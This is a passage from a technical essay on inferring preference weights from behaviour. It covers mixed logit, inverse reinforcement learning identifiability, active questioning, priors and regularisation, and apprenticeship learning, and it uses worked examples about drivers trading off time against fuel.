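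In *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, Small, Winston and Yan (2005) fitted a *mixed logit*, in which the coefficients vary from driver to driver, to observed and stated choices about paying for an uncongested express route. They found that motorists placed a high value on travel time and reliability, but that these values differed widely between them. A single set of weights for all motorists could therefore be estimated precisely and still describe few of them well.

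Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, used the combined method to predict how changes in service would shift travellers between modes. Their model accurately reproduced observed totals. This is good evidence that the model is useful for forecasting, but weaker evidence that its weights are correct, because errors in several weights can cancel out in a total.

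### What the Swiss train survey can support

The train study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimates value weights from stated preferences. Each passenger gave nine answers, which are too few to estimate individual weights. Even if the differences were uncorrelated, the standard error of one coefficient would be about 0.67 for a passenger with weak preferences. Sorting the passengers into groups pools their answers but requires assuming that everyone in a group has the same weights.

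The resulting weights depend heavily on how the model was trained. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the value scores and the weights together, and penalise scores that put two connections in the wrong order on a value. In the main experiment, the algorithm raises the penalty until every pair with a specified order is correct. In a comparison run, they kept the penalty small:

| Penalty | Groups, with weights on (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched |
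|---|---|---|
| Raised until the order is correct | 262 people: (0.02, 0.05, 0.92); 88: (0.70, 0.04, 0.26); 38: (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 84.5% |
| Kept small | 166 people: (0.01, 0.50, 0.49); 149: (0.12, 0.00, 0.88); 73: (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 86.4% |

With the small penalty, the group that cares mainly about time disappears. The scores also violate some of the specified orderings, which is a good reason to prefer the main result. But the main result is not very stable either, since its time weight of 0.70 is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.16.

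One reason for this is that the scores come from orderings. The algorithm is told that a 20-minute trip is better for time than a 30-minute one, but not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show why this matters with three options. On the first value, A is best, then C, then B. On the second, B is best, then C, then A. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C:

| | A | B | C | Weights that fit |
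|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4), among others |
| Second set of scores | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | none |

Both sets of scores have the right orderings. With the second set, preferring A to B requires more weight on the first value, while preferring B to C requires more weight on the second. The paper uses this example to argue for learning the scores and weights together. The example also shows that the learned weights depend on score differences that the orderings do not determine.

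Two further comparisons show how much the fit depends on this freedom. When they learned the scores first and then fitted a single weighting, the model matched 75.0% of the choices, compared with 80.7% when they learned both together. A network that ignored the three values matched 96.4%. They take this to mean that passengers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, although some of the improvement may be overfitting.

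The data would support firmer conclusions about time and cost if an analyst scored time directly in minutes and cost in money, as transport economists do. The analyst should also compute the correlation across pairs between the difference in time and the difference in cost, which the study does not report. Comfort would remain difficult to score until someone specified how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one change of train.

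### Choosing the next question

A researcher who can see each answer before asking the next question needs far fewer questions. Suppose he knows a deterministic driver's weight on time lies between 0.4 and 0.8. He asks whether she would lose 2 units of time to save 3 units of fuel, which is worthwhile if her weight is below 0.6. Either answer halves the interval, and four such questions reduce its width to 0.025. Starting from no knowledge, four questions narrow the interval to less than 0.1. Narrowing it that far with random choices took about 30 choices when the values were uncorrelated and 440 when their correlation was 0.99.

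With a noisy driver, he should ask where the remaining weightings make different predictions. This is not the same as asking where her answer is hardest to predict. Suppose only weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on time remain, both equally likely, and her sharpness is 1:

| First route compared with the second | Chance she takes it if her weight is 0.3 | Chance she takes it if her weight is 0.7 | Expected information |
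|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Better by 3 on both time and fuel | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Better by 5.5 on time, worse by 5.5 on fuel | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The last column is his uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if he knew her weight. She has no reason to prefer either of two identical routes, so her choice between them would be completely unpredictable even if he knew her weight. He needs 1 bit to decide between two equally likely weights, and the trade-off question provides just over half of that.

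With three or more values, he can draw many weightings that fit her answers so far, compute this quantity for each candidate question, and ask the question that scores best. He should keep some probability on weightings that her answers make unlikely. If he discards half the interval after each answer, one careless answer can permanently rule out her true weight.

This method suits a researcher who has access to the driver but little of her time. It doesn't remove the difficulty with hypothetical questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, warn that people may struggle to judge abstract comparisons and give biased answers. They recommend using real decisions made under uncertainty instead.

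### Decisions with uncertain outcomes

An emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Her choice shows how she weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack only if the diagnosis is uncertain. When the diagnosis is certain either way, all sensible doctors make the same choice, however they weigh the two errors.

Laidlaw and Russell write *c* for the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − *c* for the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from treating and *q*(1 − *c*) from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat when *q* is at least *c*, and an observer can estimate *c* from the probability at which she starts treating.

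Only cases close to this threshold help him locate it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that he can estimate *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

log(2/δ) / (*p*ε)

decisions, where *p* is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is 74 decisions if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 738 if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common. No method can need fewer decisions by more than a constant factor. If every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

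The same idea can separate time from fuel even when the two never conflict once the outcome is known. Suppose a motorway is better than a back road by 2 on time and 1 on fuel when it is clear, and worse by 1 on time and 2 on fuel when it is jammed. If a driver knows only that the chance of a jam is *q*, the motorway's expected advantage is 2 − 3*q* on time and 1 − 3*q* on fuel. For any *q* between 1/3 and 2/3, it is better on time and worse on fuel. With weight *w* on time and 1 − *w* on fuel, its total advantage is 1 + *w* − 3*q*, so she switches to the back road when *q* reaches (1 + *w*)/3. For example, if she switches at *q* = 0.5, her weight on time is 0.5.

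This only works if the ratio of time to fuel differs between the outcomes. If the motorway were better by 2 on both time and fuel when clear, and worse by 1 on both when jammed, every driver would switch at the same point, however they weighed time against fuel.

The observer also has to know what the agent believes. If the driver thinks jams are 5 percentage points more likely than the forecast says, she will switch when the forecast reaches 0.45, and the observer will estimate her weight at 0.35 instead of 0.5. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker minimises expected loss, but they allow for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer knows which evidence she uses, the number of decisions he needs has the same form as before. If he doesn't, it grows with 1/ε² and he needs a further technical condition. Their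 theorems do not cover people who treat probabilities in other ways, for instance by giving small risks too much weight.

### Watching the agent in two environments

Some agents can't answer questions, and some observers have only records. They may still be able to learn more by comparing behaviour in different places. Suppose that fuel is always 2 × time on one network and 0.5 × time on another. Neither network offers a trade-off. But a noisy driver's choices show how strongly she responds to a minute of extra travel, which includes the fuel that the minute uses:

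w_time + 2 × w_fuel = 3 on the first network

w_time + 0.5 × w_fuel = 1.5 on the second.

The only solution is w_time = w_fuel = 1, or one half each after rescaling. A deterministic driver would take the fastest route on both networks, so the driver's choices would reveal nothing about the weights.

The calculation assumes she is equally attentive on both networks. If she is half as attentive on the second, the observer will measure 0.75 instead of 1.5. He will then conclude that w_fuel = 1.5 and w_time = 0, even though she cares equally about fuel and time.

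For general sequences of actions, Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines even an unknown reward, up to a constant. In one environment, adding any potential-shaping term to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Those terms differ when actions lead to different places or the agent discounts the future differently, so observing both environments leaves only the changes to the reward that affect behaviour in neither.

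Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that an observer can run on a computer. For known scores, his unknowns are the numbers *v*₁ and *v*₂, one per state in each environment, and the *d* weights. Every action *a* gives him two blocks of equations, with these coefficients:

| Requirement | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both environments imply the same reward | *I* − γ₁*T*₁ | −(*I* − γ₂*T*₂) | 0 |
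| The reward is a weighted sum of the scores | *I* − γ₁*T*₁ | 0 | −*f* |

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action *a*, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, *f* contains the scores, and *I* is the identity matrix. With *n* states, the stacked matrix has 2*n* + *d* columns. If its rank is 2*n* + *d*, the behaviour determines the weights exactly. If some weighted sum of the scores is the same everywhere, the highest possible rank is 2*n* + *d* − 1, and the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

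Rolland and colleagues tried this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest. They used two environments with different amounts of random variation in productivity, each with 400 states. Without known scores, the matrix had a rank of 552, but it needed 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known scores: output, remaining capital and investment. The rank was now 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. This result depended largely on the known scores, and with them one environment might have been enough.

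They also give a safety margin for estimated transition probabilities when the scores are unknown, because small errors can raise a matrix's rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the observer should check that the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2 × number of actions) × the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

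On real roads, a second environment could come from a closed bridge, a new toll or a new car. The Los Angeles simulations by Ahn and colleagues suggest that a driver who changes from a petrol car to an electric one will face quite different choices on the same streets. The observer has to assume that her weights stayed the same, which is doubtful if she bought the electric car because she had started to care more about energy. Tran and colleagues find that evidence is still limited, both from actual interventions and on transfer between transport networks.

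### Choosing which environment to watch

A researcher who can choose the environment, as in a driving simulator, can look for the most informative one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-phase method. The algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information to what it already has, observes the agent there and updates the estimate.

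The algorithm scores each network by its largest gain relative to the information already collected. Suppose the data so far contain 100 units of information about the sum of a driver's two coefficients and 1 unit about their difference. Network A would add 10 units about the sum and 0.1 about the difference, while network B would add 0.5 about each. A's relative gain is 0.1 for both the sum (10/100) and the difference (0.1/1). B's largest relative gain is 0.5, for the difference (0.5/1), so the algorithm picks B, although A would add about ten times as much information in total.

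Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. This error is how much worse the agent would do, by her true reward, if she followed the learned reward, not how inaccurate the learned weights are. For environments outside the available set, the error includes an extra term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

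They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments:

| How the algorithm picked training environments | Loss × 100, evenly varied set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
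| Always the same one | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Using several environments mattered most when they were evenly varied. Choosing among them mattered more when some were nearly redundant and others unusual, and made no difference when they all revealed the same thing. In a second test with 100 mazes, picking the most informative maze from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100.

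The algorithm often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated agent wanders at random, which shows that no place it can reach is better than another.

The version without a first phase did best, although the proof requires one, so that requirement is probably stricter than necessary. The experiments were small, and the agents followed the assumed noise model with a known noise level. Villin and colleagues show that assuming the wrong noise level adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. The method is most attractive when the environment is easy to change and each demonstration takes a lot of effort, as when a skilled operator has to control a robot.

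### Creating conflicts for language models

A developer who wants to know how a user weighs helpfulness against correctness can show her pairs of answers in which the two conflict. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, where they have a correlation of 0.94, about one ordinary pair in nine should qualify. But selecting these pairs helps less than one might expect, because qualities that rise and fall together usually conflict only slightly. For a user with weak preferences, 100 comparisons would give the following errors, with differences in each quality rescaled to a variance of 1:

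| Pairs shown | Standard error of the difference between the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 1.15 |
| Ordinary pairs in which the qualities conflict | 0.82 |
| New pairs, better by 1 on one quality and worse by 1 on the other | 0.20 |

Writing new answers takes more work, but each comparison is then as useful for this purpose as about 33 ordinary ones. The developer would still need some other pairs to find how sharply the user responds.

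A researcher can test a language model's own priorities in a similar way. He might ask it for feedback on a business plan with a serious flaw, so that it can't be fully candid without discouraging the user. If the model chooses candour in 70% of such cases, it could still give kindness more weight. For example, if each case puts 2 units of candour at stake against 1 unit of kindness, coefficients of 1 for candour and 1.15 for kindness produce the same 70%. To find the exchange rate between the two values, he has to vary the stakes, from a weak slogan to a plan that would cost the user her savings, and find where the model is equally likely to choose candour or kindness.

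Language models are convenient for collecting these choices because a researcher can put the same request to a fresh copy hundreds of times. Repetition measures the response to that request very precisely, but it gives only one row of the matrix *D*, so the researcher also needs many different requests, and should reword each one in case the model is responding to a particular phrase. If the model can answer freely, it may give a reply that is both kind and candid, which doesn't test the trade-off, but forcing it to pick one of two replies removes an option it would have in ordinary use.

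### Are artificial conflicts representative?

Weights from artificial conflicts are useful only if the agent weighs her values the same way in ordinary cases, and she may not. Asking a driver to trade time against fuel draws her attention to fuel, which she might never think about on the way to work. The researcher may also need large differences between the options to get clear answers, but a driver who would give up 2 minutes for a small saving in fuel may refuse to give up 40 minutes for a saving 20 times as large.

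Ordinary choices are a poor check on the survey's results for the same reason that the researcher needed artificial ones. With a correlation of 0.99 between the values, even 1,000 real trips would fit almost any survey result. The researcher would have to find a place where the values conflict in real choices, as time and money did for the Californian commuters, and compare the weights there.

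## What assumptions can add when no better choices are available

An observer sometimes can't get more informative choices, perhaps because the trips lie years in the past or because no road in the area trades time against fuel. If he still wants a single weighting, he needs an assumption that picks one from the feasible set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) finds no general consensus on how to pick, and researchers often go by the task at hand or a rule of thumb. Some of these assumptions are claims about the agent that may be true or false, while others are conventions that would produce a unique answer for any agent.

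### Fuel at twice the time

Suppose that fuel = 2 × time on every option. The two values are then collinear, so a noisy driver's choices can fix only a weighted sum of her weights. Say the observer sets her noise level by convention, and unlimited data tell him that

w_time + 2 × w_fuel = 1,

before he rescales the weights to sum to 1. Weights of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) on time and fuel both satisfy this, and so does every other point on the line.

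Most fitting programs would still return one answer, because they use *regularisation*, which adds a small penalty for large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the program returns (0.2, 0.4), which gives fuel twice the weight of time. If it is the sum of their absolute values, the program returns (0, 0.5), which gives time no weight, because a unit of weight on fuel contributes twice as much to the equation as a unit on time.

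Both answers change with the unit of fuel. In this table, the weights are converted back to the original unit so that the rows are comparable:

| Unit of fuel | Relation in that unit | Smallest sum of squares | Smallest absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fuel = 2 × time | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Twice as large | fuel = time | (0.5, 0.25) | any non-negative split |
| Four times as large | fuel = 0.5 × time | (0.8, 0.1) | (1, 0) |

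With the absolute penalty, changing the unit switches the estimate from a driver who cares only about fuel to one who cares only about time. These penalties are useful for prediction because they prevent wild estimates such as (41, −20), which also satisfies the equation. But they are only conventions when used to infer what the driver cares about.

An algorithm without a penalty also settles on one pair of weights, which depends on the starting point, as in Roadworld. Here each step changes the fuel weight by twice as much as the time weight, so a search that starts from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.4, 0.3). A search that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4), the same result as penalising the squared weights.

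### What a prior returns

A Bayesian observer states his assumption openly, as a prior distribution over the weights. The likelihood of the driver's choices depends only on the sum *s* = w_time + 2 × w_fuel. If *u* is any number that says where on the line the weights lie, then

posterior(*s*, *u*) ∝ likelihood(*s*) × prior(*s*) × prior(*u* given *s*).

The last factor does not depend on the data, so his beliefs about the split, given the sum, stay the same however many trips he observes.

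This is easy to miss when looking at one weight at a time. Suppose his prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited data, his estimate is 0.2 for time, with a standard deviation of 0.89, and 0.4 for fuel, with a standard deviation of 0.45. He seems to have learned something about each weight, but the data determined only the total of 1, and his prior determined how it was divided. If his prior standard deviations had been 2 for time and 0.5 for fuel, the same data would have led him to estimates of 0.8 and 0.1.

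A prior can still be evidence about the agent if it is based on something already known about them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. A normal distribution used only because it is a program's default setting provides no such information about the agent.

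### Non-negative weights

Requiring every weight to be at least zero cuts the infinite line down to a segment, with the weight on time between 0 and 1 and the weight on fuel between 0 and 0.5. This requirement is an assumption about the driver, and it is usually sensible because few people want to burn more fuel for its own sake.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative adds less than it seems to. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on time can still be anything from 0 to 1. The requirement can also be false in ways that are undetectable from the data. A driver who enjoys being on the road might have weights of −0.5 on time and 0.75 on fuel. These also satisfy the equation, so she behaves exactly like the others, and an observer who imposes the requirement rules out her true weights from the start.

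### The maximum-margin rule

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the agent's choices beat the next-best alternatives by the widest margin. *Lecture 23*, from the Indian Institute of Science, describes such rules as secondary objectives that researchers impose to get a unique answer, and says that different studies have used different ones.

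Of the three routes from earlier, A uses 10 units of time and 10 of fuel, B uses 12 and 9, and C uses 9 and 13. A deterministic driver who takes A has a time weight *w* between 1/3 and 3/4. A's lead is 3*w* − 1 over B and 3 − 4*w* over C. The rule picks *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57, because that value makes the smaller of the two leads as large as possible.

The advantage of this pick is robustness, since a weighting well inside the feasible set still predicts A if the scores are slightly off. But we have no evidence that the driver finds her choices easy, and she may have been nearly indifferent between A and C. The pick also changes when we add options that reveal nothing about her weights. For example, adding a route D with a time of 10.2 and fuel use of 11 leaves the feasible set the same, because D is worse than A on both and nobody with non-negative weights would take it. Yet it moves the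 pick to 0.53, because A's lead over D is only 1 − 0.8*w*.

The rule also needs a limit on the size of the reward, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin. Course slides from Brown University (2024) list a cap on the reward, a term that favours sparse rewards and, for weighted sums of features, a bound on the norm of the weights. When fuel = 2 × time, the choice of limit determines the weights. The quicker route's margin is w_time + 2 × w_fuel for each minute it saves. This is largest with all the weight on fuel if the weights must sum to 1, but with two thirds of the total weight on fuel if their squares must sum to 1.

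### Assuming that few values matter

The absolute penalty is easier to defend than the squared one, because it encodes a belief that many agents care about only a few things. This is sometimes true of people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between options that differed on nine attributes. Around half of the participants relied on a single attribute when choosing between homes to rent, but only 15% did when choosing between films. An observer could therefore justify a sparse prior for choices about homes but not for choices about films.

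Even if only a few values matter, the method still has to identify them. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), which concerns language models that choose from a large set of tools, assumes two conditions to ensure this. The fit must get worse in every sparse direction, and the relevant features must not be too easy to imitate with an irrelevant one. Without the second condition, the method may select "a correlated surrogate".

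Suppose a driver cares equally about time and fuel, which are uncorrelated across her options, and the observer's list of values also includes distance, which she doesn't care about. With all three on a common scale, the second condition requires the correlations of distance with time and with fuel to add up to less than 1, so it fails if each is 0.6. Under the approximation for weak preferences, even a small absolute penalty then gives distance some weight, however much data the observer has. A large enough penalty leaves distance as the only value with any weight, because weighting distance has a similar effect to weighting both time and fuel but incurs a smaller penalty.

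### Assuming a shared structure

Shehab and colleagues study an agent whose reward can change over time. One of the two kinds of simplicity they consider is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new period. They prove that this finds the explanation with the fewest changes, but not that the agent's real reward is the simplest one that fits.

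In their test, an agent moved around a grid of 25 cells for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. Given the agent's exact behaviour, the algorithm found all five changes. When it worked from samples, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five every time, and with 200,000 it found about one. The preference for simple explanations therefore made the agent appear steadier than it was whenever data were short.

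The other kind of simplicity is that the reward at every moment combines the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. This makes the table of rewards *low-rank*, meaning that a few columns generate all the others. The test used two features, being at home and being at water. But infinitely many pairs of blends of these features generate the same table, and each pair has its own weights. Shehab and colleagues had to align the recovered features with the true ones before they could compare their result with the truth, which an observer of a real agent could not do.

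Assuming that a reward table has low rank helps more when the learner can see some of the rewards directly. If a two-by-two table has rank 1, its first row is 2 and 4, and its second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (2025) gives a recovery theorem for tables that are approximately low-rank, apart from a few exceptional entries and random noise. The theorem applies to a learner that receives some of the rewards itself, not to someone who only watches a driver and never sees an entry of her table.

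### Pooling across people

If many drivers share the same weights, an observer can combine their choices. When time and fuel are exactly collinear, this helps only if the relation between them differs across drivers, just as it helps to watch one driver on two networks. If the relation is the same for everyone, each driver's choices give the same equation. Suppose drivers in a second town, where fuel = 0.5 × time, have w_time + 0.5 × w_fuel = 0.7. Together with the first equation, this gives w_time = 0.6 and w_fuel = 0.2.

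The answer depends on the two towns having the same weights. If drivers in the first town have weights of (0.8, 0.1) and those in the second have weights of (0.5, 0.4), the equations are the same, and the pooled estimate is wrong for drivers in both towns.

When values are correlated but not perfectly so, a weaker assumption is that individuals vary around a common average. Say the difference between a driver's two coefficients varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each driver makes 100 choices. The best estimate for one driver is a weighted average of her own result and the group's. If her preferences are weak, her own result gets 76% of the weight when the values are uncorrelated, but only 3% when their correlation is 0.99. At that higher correlation, data from a thousand drivers would still determine the group average to within about 0.09, which is valuable to a transport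 planner, but each driver's individual estimate would be based almost entirely on other people's choices.

In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort agents into groups that share a weighting, as they did with the Swiss train passengers. Asking separate questions about each value helps with the scores, but the weights within a group still depend on pooling its members' choices. In one simulation, 28 agents drove cars with 14 different weightings on reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The algorithm formed four to six groups and matched about 91% of the agents' preferences in new comparisons. Because six groups can cover at most six of the 14 weightings, at least 16 of the 28 agents must have received weights that were not their own. Grouping is a reasonable way to summarize a society, but a high match rate is weak evidence that any member holds the group's weights.

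### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes a different source of information, which is that people value many things as means to others. An observer who knows some of a person's values can therefore work out more of them. In his example, Miriam wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. His formula adds the intrinsic value of an outcome to its impact on other outcomes she cares about. Each impact is the change in the other outcome's probability multiplied by how much better it is for her if that other outcome happens. If avoiding the flu is worth 100 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 10. If she thinks she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth nothing to her.

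Assumptions can settle the split between time and fuel. Suppose the driver cares about fuel only because it costs money, one unit of fuel costs €0.10, and her choices on toll roads show that a minute is worth €0.30 to her. Her weight on time is then three times her weight on fuel, which together with the original equation gives (0.6, 0.2). Unlike the answer from a penalty, this one doesn't depend on the choice of units, because the price per unit changes with them.

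The weak point is the assumed structure. If she also worries about emissions, and avoiding a unit of fuel is worth €0.30 to her in total, both weights become 1/3. Miriam may get vaccinated to protect a relative, or because her employer insists. So the original difficulty recurs with basic values, because several sets of them can explain the same instrumental value. The calculation also depends on beliefs about prices and fuel use, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on a value that rests on a false belief, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless. He also offers no experiment.

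### What people say about their reasons

An observer can also ask the driver why she chose as she did. Her answer may reveal a priority that her choices can't, if she knows it and reports it honestly.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared stated reasons with choices in a Dutch survey on energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting residents organise their own energy or leaving it to the market. Of the participants, 876 explained at least one choice, and annotators marked which values each explanation mentioned.

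The choice-only method scored each value by adding up the points a person gave to the options relevant to it. Cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six options, so it scored 100 and ranked first for everyone, whatever they chose. But choices can't reveal the weight of a value that is equally relevant to every option.

The combined method gave priority to people's stated reasons. If someone explained their choice of an option by citing one value but not another that the method had ranked higher, the method stopped counting the omitted value for that option. Two human evaluators then read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as choices alone did.

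That result is weaker than it sounds. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made. They also read the same explanations that the method used, which favours any method based on explanations. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the combination, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

In a stricter test, Morris and colleagues asked participants after the 100 choices how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's influential view that people mostly make up such explanations afterwards. But individuals' accuracy ranged from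 near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits reliably predicted it.

The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the experimenters varied the attributes so that choices could reveal the weights. A commuter whose fastest road is always her most economical one has never had to choose between time and fuel, so she may have less to report. Her statement is still better evidence than a penalty about how her weight is split between the two. If she accurately reports that a minute matters two to four times as much to her as a unit of fuel, her weight on time lies between 0.50 and 0.67.

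### Reporting the estimate

Anyone who publishes a weighting should state which part comes from the data and which from the assumption. When values are collinear or nearly collinear, they should report the combination of weights that the data determine well separately from the split between the individual values, and show how much that split changes under a competing assumption.

A good report on the driver in this example would state that her choices fix w_time + 2 × w_fuel at 1, and would specify the units and noise level. It would add that her choices are compatible with any split between time and fuel that satisfies this equation. It would then give (0.6, 0.2) as the estimate if she cares about fuel only for its price, and cite the toll-road choices as the source for the value of a minute. It would also note that a concern for emissions could make the two weights equal.

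## What a learned weighting still guarantees for the same kind of choices

An observer who can't determine a driver's weights may still predict her routes well and choose well on her behalf. Any weighting that fits her choices will reproduce the trips he has already seen, and a learner that copies her driving can come close to matching her time and fuel use. He has to test separately whether the weighting also correctly ranks the routes she turned down.

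### The same behaviour on the same choices

Suppose a deterministic driver repeats a recorded trip. Unless two routes tie, every weighting in her feasible set recommends the route she took before, so her regret is zero whichever weighting the observer uses. This holds only if the routes, their scores and her priorities are unchanged. If roadworks slow down the highway, for example, its score changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

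### Nearly the same time, fuel and comfort

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a computer to learn driving from a demonstration because they doubted that anyone could write down the right trade-offs. They assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known scores, and proved that the learner can do about as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own weights, without finding those weights.

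Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the demonstrator's average total score on each value, and μ₁′, μ₂′, … the learner's. Under weights *w*, the difference between their average totals is

*w*₁(μ₁ − μ₁′) + *w*₂(μ₂ − μ₂′) + …

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this difference by the length of the weight vector times the length of the gap vector. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the weight vector has a length of at most 1, so the learner loses at most ε whenever the gap vector has a length of at most ε. For non-negative weights that sum to 1, the difference is a weighted average of the gaps, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the learner comes within 0.1 of the driver on time and within 0.05 on fuel, their weighted totals differ by at most 0.1 under any such weighting.

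The bound holds for all weightings at once, so the observer doesn't need to know which one is hers, and a close match isn't evidence of which it is. In Roadworld, the four clearly wrong weightings changed each average score by at most 0.14, on scores of roughly −5 to −10.

The learner has to match each value separately. If its trips take 2 more units of time and use 2 fewer units of fuel than the demonstrated trips, the totals are equal for someone who weights time and fuel equally, but a driver who cares only about time is 2 units worse off.

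Abbeel and Ng's algorithm achieves the match as follows:

1. Start with any way of driving and calculate its average scores.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every way of driving on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best way of driving for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The algorithm outputs a list of ways of driving, most of them computed from different weights. To match the demonstrator's averages, the learner may have to pick one at random before each trip, with fixed probabilities. The output may then contain no single weighting that anyone could read as the demonstrator's priorities.

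With *k* values, the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after watching

2*k* / *e*² × log(2*k*/δ)

trips, where *e* is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible total. For three values, a loss of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 2,900 trips, although a few were nearly enough in a test on a simulated grid. The correlation between the values does not appear in the formula. By contrast, the number of choices needed to estimate the weights themselves grows steeply with the correlation.

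Abbeel and Ng also tried the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle lane, and the middle lane to the left:

| | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's share of time | 13.3% | 20.3% | 59.8% |
| Learner's share of time | 9.0% | 22.9% | 60.4% |
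| Learned weight | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |

The learner divided its time between the lanes in roughly the same way as the demonstrator, but its weights for the left and middle lanes were practically equal. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The lane times matched less closely in the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learner spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%.

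The guarantee requires a nearly complete list of values. If the driver also cares about something that isn't on the list, the possible loss grows in proportion to how much the missing part can matter at any moment. The learner must also face the same roads with the same mix of starting points. The guarantee applies to averages, so a learner could be five minutes slower on the way to work and five minutes faster on the way home. That is harmless if the driver cares about total time, but not if she has a meeting in the morning.

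### Why correlation makes mistakes in the weights cheap

Suppose the time and fuel scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. The totals under two weightings, *w* and *v*, then have a correlation of

*r* = [*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + ρ(*w*₁*v*₂ + *w*₂*v*₁)] / √[(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2ρ*w*₁*w*₂)(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + 2ρ*v*₁*v*₂)].

For more than two values with correlation matrix *R*, the formula is *w*ᵀ*Rv* / √(*w*ᵀ*Rw* × *v*ᵀ*Rv*). For the nearly opposite weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it reduces to (0.18 + 0.82ρ)/(0.82 + 0.18ρ).

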